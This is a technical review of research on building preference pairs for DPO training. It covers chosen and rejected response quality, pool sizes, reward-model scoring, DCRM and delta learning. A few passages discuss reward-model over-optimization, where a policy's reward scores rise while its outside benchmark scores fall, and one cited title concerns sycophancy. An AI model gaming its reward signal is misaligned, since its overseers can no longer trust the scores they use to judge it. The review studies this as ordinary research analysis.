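Pan and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the gains from better chosen responses as rising steadily on every benchmark. They also tested general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and the ability to follow precise instructions (IFEval). On UltraFeedback, the mathematics and instruction scores fell between the low and medium tiers before they rose. On Open Assistant 2, all seven trained policies scored lower on following instructions (66.5 to 72.7) than the untrained model (74.3).

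The rejected response's quality also had some effect. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose at every step as the rejected response got worse, though by less than three points in all. On TruthfulQA, pairing the best response with the worst gave 62.2, compared with 58.6 to 59.4 for the other three rejected tiers. That difference is about half the gain from improving the chosen response, which raised the score from 56.1 to 62.2.

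Quality in these experiments means the Skywork score. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model scores are imperfect but offer some evidence for using them. On 10,000 prompts where Skywork and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently, training on the data Skywork selected produced the better policy. This suggests that the scores are useful, but a benchmark with the same bias as Skywork would give the same result.

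The tiers also mix responses from several sources, so the best response may come from a different author than the high-tier one, with different knowledge and habits. A larger pool from one policy only provides rarer examples of what that policy can already write. Selection also inflates the score, so in the normal-error model a two-point gain on Skywork would correspond to only one point of true reward.

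### Separating quality from margin

In the tier experiment, a better chosen response also widened the margin. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more sets of pairs from UltraFeedback, in which they controlled the chosen response's quality and the margin separately. The names below are descriptive.

| Set of pairs | Average chosen score | Average margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, wide margin | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
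| Worse chosen, wide margin | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Better chosen, narrow margin | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Worse chosen, narrow margin | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| Chosen from the first set, narrower margin | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Chosen from the third set, wider margin | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

With the margin almost constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 percentage points when the margin was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. Widening the margin while keeping the same chosen responses added 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other, even though the margin more than tripled there.

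Pan and colleagues also report that a wider margin adds 3.0 to 4.6 points at constant quality. But the chosen responses they compare differ in average score (−2.98 and −3.56 in one comparison, −5.15 and −6.59 in the other), so part of that gain comes from quality. The figures of 0.8 and 1.4 are better estimates of the margin's effect.

The fifth set in the table combines the first set's chosen responses with the third set's rejected responses, so it differs from the third set only in its chosen responses. These score only 0.58 points higher than the third set's, yet the win rate is 3.2 points higher. Small improvements in the chosen response seem to matter more than large changes to the rejected one, at least with these response sources and this reward model.

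If the policy learns mostly from the chosen response, occasionally swapping two good responses does little harm. Marking an overrated bad response as chosen does more, though each mistake counts as one label error.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone

If the chosen response matters this much, the rejected one might be unnecessary. Pan and colleagues studied a version of DPO that keeps the chosen responses fixed while the current policy generates a new rejected response at each step. They proved that for small β this is nearly equivalent to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with weak regularization towards the reference policy.

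This happens because every pair gets roughly equal weight at small β. The policy generates each rejected response in proportion to its probability, so lowering them all in that proportion has no net effect once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, which leaves only the push towards the chosen responses.

| Training on the best tier | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
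|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses only | 35.8% | 18.7% |
| DPO with fresh rejected responses | 37.6% | 19.0% |
| Ordinary DPO, best vs worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |

On UltraFeedback, fine-tuning without any rejected responses reached 35.8%, almost as high as ordinary DPO. Most of the gain in this experiment can therefore come from imitating good answers.

Fine-tuning a policy on the best of five responses it sampled itself can at most turn it into the best-of-5 policy, whereas the formula for DPO allowed something closer to best-of-41. The chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' best tier came from elsewhere and were probably better than what the policy usually wrote, so the policy had more to gain by copying them. Fine-tuning and DPO nearly tied in their experiments, but this may not hold when the policy samples its own pool, because the contrast with a rejected response can then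 add more.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They took 10% of the UltraFeedback prompts and sampled eight responses to each from the starting model. They paired the highest-scoring of the eight with the original chosen response and marked whichever scored higher as chosen. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, although they report no change in the chosen responses' average score. Replacing a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate more than changing the tier of every rejected response. Replacing 20% did no better than 10%, and when the original chosen responses were poor, the gain was only one or two points. The source of the rejected response seems to matter in a way that its score doesn't capture. However, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

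### Chosen responses from the policy's own pool of 16

Kim and colleagues tested better chosen responses by drawing them from a pool of sampled responses. They started from the same model as Pan and colleagues and used UltraFeedback prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses and replaced the original chosen response if one of the 16 scored higher. They trained a policy on these pairs, sampled 16 new responses per prompt from it, and trained it again.

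To compare two policies, they took the best of eight responses from each and counted how often one policy's best scored higher. The first-round policy won 52.7% of the time against a policy trained on the original pairs, and the second-round policy won 58.6% of the time against that same policy. The reward model that scored these responses had also selected the training data, so any mistakes it made in selection would count as improvements here.

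| Training data | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 64.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| First round with pools of 16 | 62.9 | 55.2 | 80.8 | 76.2 |
| Second round with pools of 16 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 77.0 | 68.6 |

The reward model's scores rose while scores on outside tests fell, by 7.5 points in instruction-following and 3.5 in mathematics. This is the pattern one would expect from over-optimization. Kim and colleagues describe the results as largely stable and see no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, but declines of this size are hard to call stable. The second policy also had more training than the others, and Kim and colleagues don't give benchmark scores for a policy trained equally long on the original pairs, so the decline might come from the extra training and not from the selection.

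### When sampling changes where training ends

In other circumstances, the pool size should not affect the final policy. Kim and colleagues analyse a procedure that pairs the best of n responses with a fresh one, then randomly labels one as chosen and the other as rejected, using Bradley-Terry probabilities. With enough data covering every response, the optimal policy is the same as in the derivation of DPO, whatever the value of n.

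A larger n then changes only how quickly training reaches the same result. Most pipelines break this condition by always marking the top-scored response as chosen, so n and β interact in them. Drawing the labels at random would in theory remove the interaction, but not the reward model's biases, since its scores would still set the probabilities.

Kim and colleagues analyzed the effect on training speed in a simplified model where each response is a single number and its reward depends on its distance from the right answer. Picking the best of n gives larger updates and more information per pair when the policy is far from the right answer. Once the policy is close, the chosen responses all lie near its average, and each pair carries at most three-quarters of the information of an ordinary pair. The benefit of a larger n may therefore shrink as the policy improves. The model assumes a reward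 without errors, so it provides no evidence about noise.

Better coverage of rare responses is a more lasting reason to sample more. Both groups prove that, ignoring the effect of similar responses, DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in a pair. An answer that the policy writes 2% of the time appears in 10% of pools of 5 and in 73% of pools of 64. If it is the only correct answer to a problem, most small pools will contain no correct answer.

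Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, warn that the finding that pool size doesn't matter holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They mainly study IPO, a variant of DPO, and prove similar results for DPO itself. When preferences are consistent but don't fit the formula, drawing more comparisons from the best responses can widen the differences that the policy learns among them. The policy then gives the top answers more often, and its responses vary less.

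Repeating the process makes this stronger. In the calculation above, one round with n = 5 and β = 0.1 gives the best-of-41 policy. If that policy generates the next pools and also becomes the new reference, a second round picks the best of 41 responses that are each already the best of 41, which is equivalent to best-of-1,681. Chen and colleagues prove that under consistent preferences, a policy that becomes its own reference after every round eventually gives a single answer. Keeping the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come very close to it if the optimization in each round is strong enough.

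If preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can instead keep swinging between answers. Chen and colleagues simulated both cases with preferences derived from human ratings of four real responses per prompt. Stronger updates and a reference that followed the policy more closely increased the swings in the circular cases and reduced variety in the consistent ones. They updated probabilities directly rather than training a language model, so the simulations show the mechanism but not how many rounds a real model would take to collapse.

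## From 5 to 400 samples per prompt: when DPO improves and when it gets worse

*Finding the Sweet Spot* provides the most direct test of pool size. Xiao and colleagues trained policies on pairs from pools of 5 to 400 responses and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. When they paired the highest-scored response with the lowest-scored one, larger pools did not steadily improve the policy and often made it worse. Most of this decline disappeared when they stopped using the lowest-scored response as the rejected one.

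### Best-vs-worst pairs from larger pools

Xiao and colleagues started with four models. They fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, on example conversations. Their developers had already trained the other two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, to follow instructions. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and an open reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. Xiao and colleagues then trained each model with DPO for one pass over the preference pairs and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2.

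As n rose from 5 to 200, the win rates of the two models fine-tuned for the study fluctuated without lasting improvement. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly and then declined. Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined most clearly. The next table gives its length-controlled win rates, including a run with 400 responses per prompt.

| n, best-vs-worst pairs | Win rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.8% |
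| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Going from 2 responses per prompt to 5 added 13 percentage points, and no further increase added nearly as much. Larger pools required up to 80 times as many samples as a pool of five and gave slightly worse results, though even the policy trained on pairs from pools of 400 was 18 points better than the starting model.

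With 805 questions, a win rate near 45% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the rise from 5 to 20 samples could be chance. The fall from 5 to 400, on its own, could be chance too. But the three largest pools all had win rates of 42% to 43%, and none of the other models showed a steady gain either.

If ArmoRM's errors resemble those in the normal-error model, its labels became almost perfectly accurate over the same range of n in which the policy got worse.

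*HPS* (2025) compares a standard form of DPO with a new method at 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses per prompt. The new method gives more weight to rejected responses that are hard to tell from the chosen one. As n grew, the reward scores of the trained policies stayed about level under both methods, even though the new method's margins between preferred and other responses increased.

### Seven positions in the score distribution

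To find out which pairs to take from a large pool, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of their scores. They picked seven responses: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to 1 and 2 SD on either side of it. These form 21 possible pairs, with the higher-scored response as the chosen one. They trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, producing 84 policies.

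Pairing the response at mean + 2 SD with the one at mean − 2 SD usually gave the best results, with a win rate of 48.18% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Xiao and colleagues put the advantage over best-vs-worst pairing at about 3 points, which matches their run with pools of five. The advantage is 5 points over best-vs-worst pairs from pools of 200. When both responses were good, with mean + 2 SD as chosen and mean + 1 SD as rejected, the win rate was only 34.63%.

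They repeated part of the grid with 400 responses per prompt, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | – |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |

With the highest-scored response as chosen, win rates stayed within one point of each other for any rejected response from the mean down to mean − 2 SD, then dropped by 7 points when the lowest-scored response was rejected. Xiao and colleagues call the position at mean − 2 SD crucial, but their figures suggest that the exact position matters less within this range. Rejecting an average response worked nearly as well as rejecting a poor one, so best-vs-random pairing might also do well with a large pool, but the grid doesn't include it.

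Replacing the lowest-scored response with the one at mean − 2 SD raised the win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%, a surprisingly large gain for a small change in rank. If scores are normally distributed, about 2.3% of them lie below mean − 2 SD, which is four or five responses in a pool of 200, so the replacement was roughly the fifth-lowest.

Xiao and colleagues also tried positions 3 and 4 SD from the mean and found no significant difference from using the highest or lowest score. This is expected because the top score in a pool of 200 averages only about 2.75 SD above the mean. The response closest to mean + 4 SD is therefore nearly always the top-scoring one, so most of the pairs stay the same.

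For the same reason, one doesn't need 200 samples to get a response near mean + 2 SD. In a pool of about 27, the top score averages mean + 2 SD and the lowest averages mean − 2 SD. The winning pair in the grid therefore resembles a typical best-vs-worst pair from 27 responses, although the extremes of a small pool vary from prompt to prompt, while the grid uses nearly the same positions every time. This resemblance fits the earlier results, in which best-vs-worst pairing did best at n = 20.

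### Taking the rejected response from five samples

Xiao and colleagues finally recommend using the highest-scored of all n responses as the chosen response and the lowest-scored of five of those n, drawn at random, as the rejected one. At n = 5 this is ordinary best-vs-worst pairing. As n grows, the chosen response's score keeps rising, but the rejected response stays about as bad as before.

They describe the lowest-scoring of five responses as an effective stand-in for the one at mean − 2 SD. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages mean − 1.16 SD, which is much closer to mean − 1 SD. The difference probably matters little, since those two positions gave win rates of 48.3% and 49.1%.

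Under this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. In some cases the gains were smaller at larger n. When Xiao and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model, performance rose and then levelled off. The slowdown is unsurprising because the expected top score rises by 0.70 SD between n = 5 and n = 20 but only 0.22 SD between 200 and 400.

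The gains from a larger n were in chat. On school mathematics (GSM8K), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.9% after training with n = 5 and 77.3% with n = 200. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 40.6% to 39.7%. Xiao and colleagues rightly report no drop below the untrained model, but sampling 40 times as many responses brought no clear benefit on these tests.

Their main comparison with earlier work needs care, because its figures come from two teams:

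| Training data and method | n | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst, DPO | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | Meng, Xia and Chen |
| Best-vs-worst, DPO | 5 | 45.2% | 47.9% | Xiao and colleagues |
| Best-vs-worst, DPO | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | Xiao and colleagues |
| New rejected response, DPO | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | Xiao and colleagues |

The first row comes from Meng, Xia and Chen's *SimPO* (2024), which introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Xiao and colleagues use that row in their comparison and report their own n = 5 result in an appendix. In the comparison, best-vs-worst pairing scores 6.2 points lower at n = 400 than at n = 5, and the new method beats the old one at n = 5 by 0.9 points. With Xiao and colleagues' own n = 5 result, the drop is 3.2 points and the new method's lead is 3.9.

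The 49.1% result also seems to come from the grid rather than the lowest-of-five rule, because both of its win rates match the run that used 400 responses and took the rejected one from mean − 2 SD. Training with the SimPO loss reached 53.7% on best-vs-worst pairs from only five responses, higher than any DPO run here, though its raw win rate was lower than the new method's.

### Why the lowest-scored response hurts

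Xiao and colleagues suspect that the policy overfits to best-vs-worst pairs, because the two responses differ so obviously that it learns to separate them without learning much about good answers. Among six kinds of pair that used the highest-scored response as the chosen one, best-vs-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss. The loss fell further as n rose from 5 to 400, but the win rate didn't improve.

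The policy saw each pair only once, so it can't have overfitted only by memorising them. A low loss late in training shows that it could already separate pairs it had not yet trained on. It had learned a general difference between chosen and rejected responses, but this did little to improve the answers it wrote. Meng and colleagues found something similar when they increased the target margin in the SimPO loss. The policy ranked held-out pairs more and more accurately, while its AlpacaEval win rate rose and then fell.

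Xiao and colleagues' mathematical argument is less convincing. They note that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows roughly as 2√(2 log n) standard deviations. The logistic function of that gap approaches 1 as n grows, so they conclude that the learning signal fades. But the reward model's scores don't enter DPO's loss. ArmoRM's scores also lie close together. In *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025), best-vs-worst pairs from pools of five had average ArmoRM margins of 0.03 to 0.04 when the policies wrote their own responses. Even if the margin were three times as wide, the logistic function would be about 0.53, far from 1.

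The 400-response grid gives a more direct reason to doubt that wide margins are the problem. If scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about 2.97 SD from the mean. Pairing the highest-scoring response with one at mean − 2 SD gives a gap of about 4.97 SD, as does pairing one at mean + 2 SD with the lowest-scoring response. Training on the first kind of pair gave a win rate of 49.1%, and training on the second gave 39.4%. If the gap alone lowered the win rate, the two should have performed about equally.

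Other work on easy and hard pairs points both ways:

- In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), easy pairs gave a lower training loss, wider margins and better alignment than difficult ones, so a low loss isn't a warning sign by itself.
- *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours difficult pairs, as measured by DPO's own log-ratios, and finds that they beat other selections of the same data in most comparisons.
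- *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) covers questions with checkable answers. Pairing the correct answer that the model itself rated highest with the incorrect one it rated lowest beat random correct-incorrect pairs by 5.4 points. Extreme pairs did well here, with a check on the labels.
- *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes medical models trained with arbitrary wrong answers as the rejected responses. In two of three, the loss crashed towards zero and accuracy ended 8 and 14 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The third, which knew the least medicine to begin with, improved.

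The medical result is a reason to look at which rejected responses make a pair easy. In a pool of 400, the lowest-scored response may be broken, for example because it breaks off or repeats one sentence. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are broken and the reward model scores them lowest. As with the overrated 1% in the earlier example, a larger pool is more likely to contain one. A broken response would be the rejected one in 5% of pairs from pools of 5, 45% from pools of 60 and 98% from pools of 400. Under the lowest-of-five rule, the figure stays at 5% however large n becomes.

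DPO would learn from such pairs to avoid broken text, which the policy rarely wrote anyway. As *Rethinking DPO* points out, the logarithm makes the loss more sensitive to changes in a small probability, so the unlikely rejected response can dominate the updates. A good chosen response would then have little influence on the policy.

This explanation fits the grid best, because the damage appears when the rejected response has the lowest score and almost disappears when it ranks a few places higher. It could also explain why Pan and colleagues found that the rejected response mattered so little. They kept only five responses per prompt, so their worst response was probably less unusual than the worst of 400. But Xiao and colleagues don't describe their lowest-scored responses, and the 1% in the calculation is invented.

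Reward-model error could affect either the chosen or the rejected response. If ArmoRM overrated the top response in a large pool, as happens in over-optimization, a response at mean + 2 SD should work better as the chosen response than the top one. It was 1.6 points better when the rejected response was at mean − 2 SD, no different when it was at mean − 1 SD, and worse in the other three comparisons. So there is little sign that using the top response did harm. There is also little sign that it helped, since the best of 400 trained the policy about as well as a response that a pool of 27 could supply.

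An error on the rejected side is harder to rule out. The lowest-scored response might be a good answer that ArmoRM badly underrated, perhaps because it was short or declined a harmful request. DPO would then train the policy away from good behaviour. Independent normal errors would almost never give a good answer the lowest score at n = 400, but errors with a heavy lower tail could.

Other results show that reward-model quality matters a good deal for this kind of selection. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), choosing prompts by the widest score gap worked worse than another selection rule, and the difference grew when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues' DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 40.3% with a weaker reward model and 48.2% with ArmoRM. That difference of almost 8 points is larger than the decline Xiao and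 colleagues found between n = 5 and n = 400.

The training settings may also have contributed. Xiao and colleagues list one β per model, and a larger pool pushes the policy further at the same β. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that changing the preference data can change the best combination of β and learning rate, and recommends tuning the two together.

One could separate these explanations by rerunning the setup that failed, which paired the best and worst of 400 responses, and changing one thing at a time. If broken responses caused the drop, removing them from the pool before picking the lowest score should restore the win rate. If reward-model error caused it, keeping only the pairs in which people agree that the chosen response is better should help. If the policy trains too hard on easy pairs, a higher β or an earlier stop should be enough, with no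 change to the data. Pairing the best of 5 with the worst of 400 would show how much damage the rejected responses do alone. Each run would need several repeats, since the effects are only a few points.

### Choosing pairs that differ mainly in quality

Best-vs-worst pairing selects responses by score alone, regardless of how else they differ. To estimate how much this matters, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. Each pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, as scored by ArmoRM. About 64% of the differences concerned something relevant, such as correctness or helpfulness, but only 42% were both relevant and in the chosen response's favour. The rest were differences in tone and style, or cases where the chosen response was no better or was worse.

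Their remedy is a measure called the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\text{margin}) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here e is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A high DCRM means that the responses differ a lot in score but little in their tokens and log-probabilities. Best-of-N² pairing calculates DCRM for every pair in the pool and trains on the pair with the highest value.

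Suppose one pair has a margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 500 and a log-probability difference of 100. Another has a margin of 0.03, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 50. Best-vs-worst pairing selects the first pair because its margin is larger. DCRM is about 30% higher for the second pair because its margin is a quarter smaller, but its combined distance is over 40% smaller.

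Huang and Goyal compared the two rules on the same pools of five responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They trained three small models with DPO, using β = 0.1 and up to two passes over the data. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the length-controlled win rates below aren't comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues.

| Starting model | Who wrote the responses | Before DPO | Best-vs-worst | Best-of-N² |
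|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | The model itself | 12.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | The model itself | 14.2% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | The model itself | 16.1% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.1% | 23.0% | 26.7% |

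The new rule gained 0 to 2 points on the policy's own responses and 2 to 4 on Mistral's. Huang and Goyal think LLaMA-2 gained nothing on its own responses because they were already very similar, which left little distance to remove.

The reported gains are larger, up to 4.5 points, for pairs that combine responses from two different models. Part of this comes from a bigger pool, because the baseline had one response from each model and best-of-N² had five from each. A fairer comparison picks the pair with the widest margin from the same ten responses. For LLaMA-3.2, the win rate was 20.0% with the original pairs, 21.7% with the widest margins and 24.5% with DCRM. For LLaMA-2, it was 14.1%, 16.2% and 16.8%, so the larger pool accounts for most of LLaMA-2's gain.

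The margin is the essential part of the formula. Dropping it and picking the most similar responses lowered LLaMA-2's win rate from 22.4% to 14.8%. The two distances matter less. Dropping the edit distance raised the length-controlled win rate to 24.0%, but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 16.1% to 14.6%. Across all the paper's datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone.

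The rule ought to be more useful in large pools, where the highest- and lowest-scored responses may have little in common and a very unusual response would usually differ greatly from every good one. Huang and Goyal tested only one increase, from 5 responses to 8, on LLaMA-2. The win rate rose from 22.4% to 23.4%. They describe this as diminishing returns, but a single increase can't show whether returns are diminishing, and they did not run best-vs-worst pairing at n = 8 for comparison. No one has yet tested whether DCRM would prevent the decline that Xiao and colleagues saw with 60 or more responses.

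## Stronger teachers as writers and as judges

Even a large pool contains only responses that the policy can write, and its ranking is only as good as its judge. A developer can try to overcome either limit by using another model as a teacher to write some of the responses or to score them. The experiments only partly support the expectation that a stronger teacher does better in both roles.

### Learning from two weak writers

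Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO can improve a policy using responses no better than its own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. They call this difference in quality the "delta".

They removed from the UltraFeedback pairs all responses by models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by fine-tuning on the chosen responses or by running DPO on the pairs. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

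| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating weaker answers made both models worse, while learning from the contrast between weak and weaker answers made them slightly better.

Geng and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with pairs in which the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading responses alone instead lowered the average to 4.4. DPO can therefore exaggerate a small, consistent difference far beyond anything in the training data, and it would do the same with a difference caused by a reward model's bias.

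### Twenty-one pairs of writers

For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. Its developers had built the Tülu 3 preference dataset for it, using responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o scoring. Geng and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from two small models and marked the response from the larger of the two as chosen, without using a judge. The benchmark averages below cover 11 tests.

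| Preference data | Chosen writer's own average | Policy's average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1% |
| Tülu 3 dataset | several models | 63.0 | 32.8% |

The pairs from the two small Qwen models did as well as the Tülu 3 dataset, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower (an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). Even when the model that wrote the chosen responses was 11 points weaker than the policy, the pairs raised the policy's average by 2.1 points.

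Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a policy on responses from each of the 21 possible pairs of models. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and they measured the gap in quality as the difference between two models' average ratings. The policy's performance rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 dataset fits the same trend.

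Training on pairs that preferred 72B responses over 32B or 14B responses made the policy worse than no DPO at all. During this training, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does more harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then pushes the policy away from good answers.

They also took the best result for each chosen writer. Moving from the 1.5B writer to the 3B writer helped, but even larger writers added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gained more than fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model. Taking the best result favours the large writers, because the 72B model had six possible partners and the 3B model only two, and the best of six noisy results tends to be higher than the best of two. This makes the finding that stronger writers add little more convincing.

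The experiment also suggests that DPO can tolerate many disputed labels when the chosen responses are better on average. Geng and colleagues had labelled the larger model's response as better in every pair from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of those labels. Using GPT-4o's labels instead changed about one label in five and lowered the policy's average from 63.4 to 62.9. The TruthfulQA score rose from 57.7 to 62.4, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell, probably because the policy's answers had become longer.

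### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier that answers yes or no. They represent each classifier as an arrow, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%. Training pushes the student towards the answers of the better teacher, θ_c, and away from those of the worse one, θ_r. On average, the student moves in the direction

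$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

With teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the part of this difference that points along the correct arrow is cos 54° − cos 72°, or 0.28. This part is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student is better than both. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

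But the improvement can be very small. If the errors of both teachers and the student are unrelated, the student's calculated accuracy peaks at 80.2% and falls to 57% with indefinite training. If the two teachers err in the same direction, their errors mostly cancel, and the student reaches 85% even with indefinite training. This may be one reason to pair two models from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did.

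### Does the gap matter more than the chosen response?

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that its margin over the rejected response adds little. Geng and colleagues say that the margin matters most once the chosen response is good enough. Much of this disagreement is only apparent.

Both groups found that very weak chosen responses limit the gain. Pan and colleagues took many of their responses from an older public dataset, so their lower tiers may well have been worse than what the policy could already write. Geng and colleagues also found that better writers helped when responses were that weak. Widening the margin may have done little for Pan and colleagues because even their narrower margins were past the point where the benefit levels off. The two groups used different scales, so this can't be checked directly. Pan and colleagues'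 formula also allows for delta learning, because it depends only on the ratio between the chosen and rejected distributions. A weak writer paired with a weaker one can produce the same ratio as two strong writers.

The benchmarks also differ. Pan and colleagues drew their main conclusion from AlpacaEval 2, while most of Geng and colleagues' tests have right answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two methods scored about the same on AlpacaEval 2. The 3B-over-1.5B pairs took the policy to 36.1%, and Pan and colleagues' best-vs-worst pairs took the same starting model to 36.5%. The comparison isn't exact, since Geng and colleagues used about six times as many pairs. Still, using responses from a 3-billion-parameter model as the preferred ones, with no judge, worked nearly as well as using the best responses that a 27-billion-parameter reward model picked from Pan and colleagues'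 data.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, however, the win rate kept rising up to the best tier. Fine-tuning on that tier alone nearly tripled the policy's win rate, so the tier's responses were clearly better than the policy's own, and by Geng and colleagues' account the gains should already have levelled off. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues picked the best response for each prompt, whereas a stronger writer only improves the average. Their reward model may also favour the same kinds of responses as AlpacaEval's judge.

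If the benefit of a wider gap levels off, a small pool could be enough to reach that point. That would fit the best-vs-worst runs by Xiao and colleagues, where n = 5 already gave nearly all the gain.

### Olmo 3's preference data

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a large-scale test in which the open model's developers first tried to improve the previous version's preference data by using stronger models to write the responses. This brought no gain, probably because the chosen and rejected responses were both so good that they differed little. When the developers made sure that the judged pairs differed clearly in quality, the results were significantly better than with the old data.

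Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the final mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model:

- 125,000 delta-learning pairs, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B.
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 open models.
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.

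The two large sets improved different skills, and the developers found that combining them worked best. Before filtering, both were biased toward longer responses. In a fifth of the pairs in each set, the chosen response was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens (judged set) or 564 tokens (delta-learning set). Removing the judge doesn't remove this bias, because a larger model may also write longer answers.

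Delta learning has worked less well on smaller policies. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference datasets for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, whose average over seven benchmarks started at 40.2%. The mixed preference data from OLMo 2 raised that average by 3.2 points. Pairing responses from the 32B and 1B versions of OLMo 2 raised it by 1.3 points, and pairing responses from Qwen3-0.6B with those from either a 4B or a 32B Qwen3 model raised it by less than 0.2. A large difference in size between the two models that write the responses evidently doesn't guarantee useful pairs.

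### The policy's own responses or someone else's

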